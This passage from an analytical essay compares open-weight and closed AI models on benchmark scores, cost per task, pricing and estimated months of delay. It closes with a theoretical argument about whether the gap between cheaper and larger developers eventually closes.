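Qwen's tokens are cheap, but it wrote about 234,000 per task, ten times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol. Turning off Qwen's reasoning cut the cost to 18 cents and the score to 4.1. Price per token mattered more on CTI-REALM, where GLM-5.3-flash wrote 1.5 times as much output as Claude Opus 5 but cost a small fraction as much.

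The choice of open-weight models explains part of the gap. Moreira and Lumburovska ran each one on one to four H100 chips and did not test Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro or the largest Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. These larger models might do much better, since size seems to matter on this task. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 29.0, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 6.8. The 7.5 is the best score among four smaller models, so it is weak evidence of how the best open-weight model available would score.

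But selection can't be the whole explanation, because two of those four models did well on CTI-REALM, where Qwen3.8-27B matched GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash came within 0.02 of GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI's models had improved in the meantime, but the type of task probably matters more. Developers train their models heavily on security work and programming, but hardly anyone had trained a model to edit another model's parameters by hand.

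The two groups also ran in different harnesses. The closed models used their developers' own coding tools, which shorten long conversations automatically. The open-weight models used a plain chat interface that deleted the oldest turns, a method that had hurt GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the gap may therefore come from the harnesses, but nobody has tested the open-weight models in a better one to measure how much.

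A larger budget alone would probably not have been enough for the open-weight models to succeed. They used 71 to 91 replies per task, at least as many as most of the strongest closed models. MiniMax-M2.7 edited the small model in 98% of its runs, and 84% of those edits scored zero.

### When an average hides the hard tasks

Benchmarks can also disagree because they mix easy and hard tasks in different proportions. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) sorted 30 artificial tasks into six levels of difficulty and compared 16 small open-weight models with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The best open-weight model overall was Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters.

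| Type of task | Gemma 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80.0% |
| Using one tool | 100% | 97.8% |
| Using two tools in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Choosing a step based on an earlier result | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Combining several sources | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Long planning with fixed constraints | 0% | 10.2% |

GPT-5 and Gemma each passed about 60% of tasks overall. Karmakar and Chatterjee decided in advance to count the models as equivalent if the difference was reliably within ten points, and it was. But Gemma's 20-point lead on the first level comes from a single task, which GPT-5 failed nine times because it paraphrased the source in words that the grader's keyword check didn't match. GPT-5 leads by 56.7% to 53.3% on average over the other five levels. A benchmark made up mostly of long planning tasks would favour GPT-5 more, although neither model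 completes such tasks reliably.

The cost gap also depends on who owns the hardware. GPT-5 cost 3.3 cents per passed task. Gemma cost 0.22 cents, a fifteenth as much, on a Mac that the study priced at 50 cents an hour, and 1.1 cents, a third as much, on a rented cloud chip. Both Gemma figures cover only the time the tasks took, so the cost per task is far higher for someone who owns a machine that sits idle most of the day.

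Such ratios can matter little when the costs are tiny. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. On the 1,586 questions based on treatment guidelines, the frontier contained two open-weight models and one closed model:

| Model | Type | Pass rate | Cost of the whole test |
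|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | open-weight | 32.2% | $2.07 |
| GLM-5.1 | open-weight | 32.5% | $3.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 37.2% | $20.68 |

The difference between the two GLM models could easily be due to chance, but Sonnet's lead is not. Sonnet cost ten times as much as GLM-5, but the extra cost averaged less than a cent per question over 2,005 questions. A hospital would pay that for five more correct decisions in a hundred.

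Two of the other three closed models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, committed to a treatment too early on about a fifth of questions, compared with 4–8% for the other models. This counted against them because the right response to about 84% of the guideline questions was to ask for more information before acting. It might not count against them on other tasks. The third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more cautious but still passed only 23.0%. GPT-5.5 cost $38.60 and passed 30.2%, but it was the best of the nine models on questions about which guideline to follow.

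The other 419 decisions came from published reports of colorectal cancer cases, on which GLM-5.1 scored 33.8% and Sonnet 28.0%. The answer key for these cases is what the patient's doctors did, which often departs from the guidelines. Whether the open-weight or the closed model did better depended on the kind of question, even with the same models and research team.

### What a list price includes

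The gap in dollar cost between open-weight and closed models reflects differences in both computation and pricing. Competition between hosts pushes open-weight prices towards the cost of the chips, while closed prices can include a larger margin. If two models each need 1 cent of chip time per task, but hosts sell the open-weight one for 1.2 cents and the closed one's developer charges 4 cents, the closed model costs users more than three times as much even though both are equally efficient.

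The price of a closed model can also fall quickly without any change to the model. Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that in August 2026 OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Liu attributes this to Chinese competition, but OpenAI released its GPT-6 models only weeks later, so the age of the GPT-5.6 models may also have contributed to its cuts. On the medical benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, Kimi K3 cost 24 times as much as Luna. Before Luna's price cut, it would have cost about five times as much.

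The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has also compared costs. In September 2025, it found that a US reference model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model. By the following spring, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more (CAISI, 2026).

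CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini by excluding US models that were significantly worse on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token, which left only that model. This is a reasonable way to find a close competitor at a similar price, but it excludes any model with expensive tokens, even one that uses few enough to be cheaper per task. CAISI also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

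Which of the two models costs less depends on the mix of tokens. CAISI used these rates, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

With the token counts of the forty-turn agent, DeepSeek's V4 Pro would cost 31 cents and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 37 cents, because cached input makes up most of the tokens. If a model instead reads a new document of 100,000 tokens and writes a 1,000-token answer, V4 Pro costs 18 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 8 cents. V4 Pro is therefore cheaper on a benchmark of long agent runs and GPT-5.4 mini on a benchmark of long documents, even if both models use the same number of tokens.

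The price of an open-weight model also depends on the seller. In the same spring, Zhang and colleagues recorded V4 Pro's price on the reseller OpenRouter as $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output, exactly a quarter of the rates CAISI used. If the cached rate was also a quarter of CAISI's, V4 Pro would have been cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven of CAISI's benchmarks.

A cheaper host may not run the same version of a model, however. Some hosts store the parameters at lower precision to save memory, which can change the answers. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, it used an 8-bit version, which seemed to be what Z.ai gives its customers, and warned that other hosts might produce different results. A chart that takes the score from one host and the price from another may therefore show a combination that no host offers.

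### How many months behind

The delay is the most widely quoted of the three gaps, and estimates from 2025 and 2026 run from about three months to eight.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | average on a general index | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | average on a general index | 4 months |
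| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a range of benchmarks | about 6 months |
| AISI | August 2026 | best open-weight models in cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The general index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models on this index at about 7 points in October 2025 and at 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, by May 2026. The two autumn estimates are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and AISI's figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). CAISI compares Chinese models with American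 ones, but both Chinese models in the table are open-weight.

The longer delays tend to come from harder or less familiar tests. V4 Pro matched models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. On CAISI's tests, some of which no developer can see, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The next table shows results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), in percent.

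| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 |

On the mathematics test, all three models score close to the maximum, so it is hard to tell them apart by their scores. On CAISI's scale of overall ability, each 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. The same difference in ability produces a much larger gap in pass rate on hard tasks than on easy ones. If V4 Pro solves a hard task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 95%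 of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6% of the time, a gap of less than five percentage points.

Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more useful than open-weight models with similar scores. This is an opinion, and it is hard to check because it concerns qualities that benchmarks miss. The large gap on the private PortBench is consistent with this claim, but the cause may be that PortBench is harder.

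The delay also depends on when it is measured. The 3.4-month delay for GLM-5.2 is measured on the day of its release, when the delay is shortest. If no better open-weight model appears for the next three months while closed models keep improving, the delay grows to 6.4 months. An average over time, such as Epoch AI's, includes these periods between releases.

Measuring a delay also requires a threshold that both kinds of model have crossed. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which reached the same level 4.3 months apart, and raises the question of whether to assign that gap to the date of the first model or the second. The newest closed records have no open-weight match yet, so their delays are unknown, and leaving them out removes some of the longest delays from the average. Luck can bias the average in the other direction, because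 the first model past a threshold often has a lucky score and benchmarks usually test more closed models, which may make closed models appear to cross thresholds too early.

None of these estimates takes cost into account. Roodman and Bye estimated that the cost of a newly reached score initially falls about 75-fold per year, or about fourfold in four months. An open-weight model that matches a closed model's score four months later at a quarter of the price may therefore be no cheaper than the closed models then available.

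### Will the gap close?

Whether cheaper developers eventually catch up depends partly on how one measures performance. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare two developers who both benefit from better chips and algorithms. One keeps its spending constant, and the other increases it exponentially. If the computation available to them is C₀ at the start, the first has effectively aᵗ × C₀ after t years and the second bᵗ × C₀, where b is greater than a and both are greater than 1. For a measure of performance P, the gap closes if

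P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t grows

If P never falls with more computation and has an upper limit, both developers' results rise towards the same limit, and the difference between them shrinks to zero. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap in pass rate on a fixed benchmark must eventually close, however much more one developer spends.

If P has no upper limit, the gap generally closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, which already grows extremely slowly. If P = log log C, the gap settles at log(log b ÷ log a), which is above zero.

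Reliability counted in nines has no upper limit. A system that is right 90% of the time has one nine, one that is right 99% of the time has two, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has three, so the number of nines is −log₁₀ of the error rate. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the error rate falls roughly as a power of computation, C^(−α). If so, the number of nines rises in proportion to log C, and the gap between the two developers grows by the same amount every year. In the next table, both developers start with an error rate of 20%. Each year, the smaller developer's error rate halves and the larger one's falls to a quarter of its previous value.

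| Year | Error rate, smaller developer | Error rate, larger developer | Gap in pass rate | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.25% | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.31% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.63% | 0.02% | 0.6 | 1.5 |

For the same two developers, the gap in pass rate widens at first and then shrinks, while the gap in nines keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving an error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. If more computation were the only cause of improvement, real error rates would therefore fall more slowly than those in the table.

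Which column matters depends on the work. Someone who asks single questions and checks the answers will hardly notice the 2.2-point gap in year 3. But if an agent must get 100 steps right in a row, each with the error rate in the table, the smaller developer's agent finishes 8% of such tasks in year 3 and the larger developer's finishes 73%. This gap also closes if tasks stay at 100 steps, because the share of tasks finished is itself a pass rate. It remains for buyers who give agents longer tasks as the agents improve.

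The same reasoning applies to inference budgets. With a reliable checker, pass@k can't exceed 100%, so a buyer who makes far more attempts gains no permanent lead in pass rate, but may keep a lead in the number of nines (99%, 99.9% and so on). Fogelson and colleagues add that time horizons have so far shown sharply diminishing returns to inference. AISI's later cyber results fit that less well, because raising the token cap 20-fold increased the estimated horizon of the best models about sevenfold.

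The theorem describes the long run and gives no date. It also assumes that every developer eventually shares the improvements in algorithms, but companies with closed models can keep some of theirs secret. Slower sharing would delay the smaller developer but not stop it, as long as some progress still spreads. The theory compares small budgets with large ones, not open-weight models with closed ones, and some developers of open-weight models spend heavily.

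For some abilities, it matters most whether a cheap model can do the task at all. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers can retry until an attack works, so a closed model that succeeded more often would save them money but would not give them a new ability.
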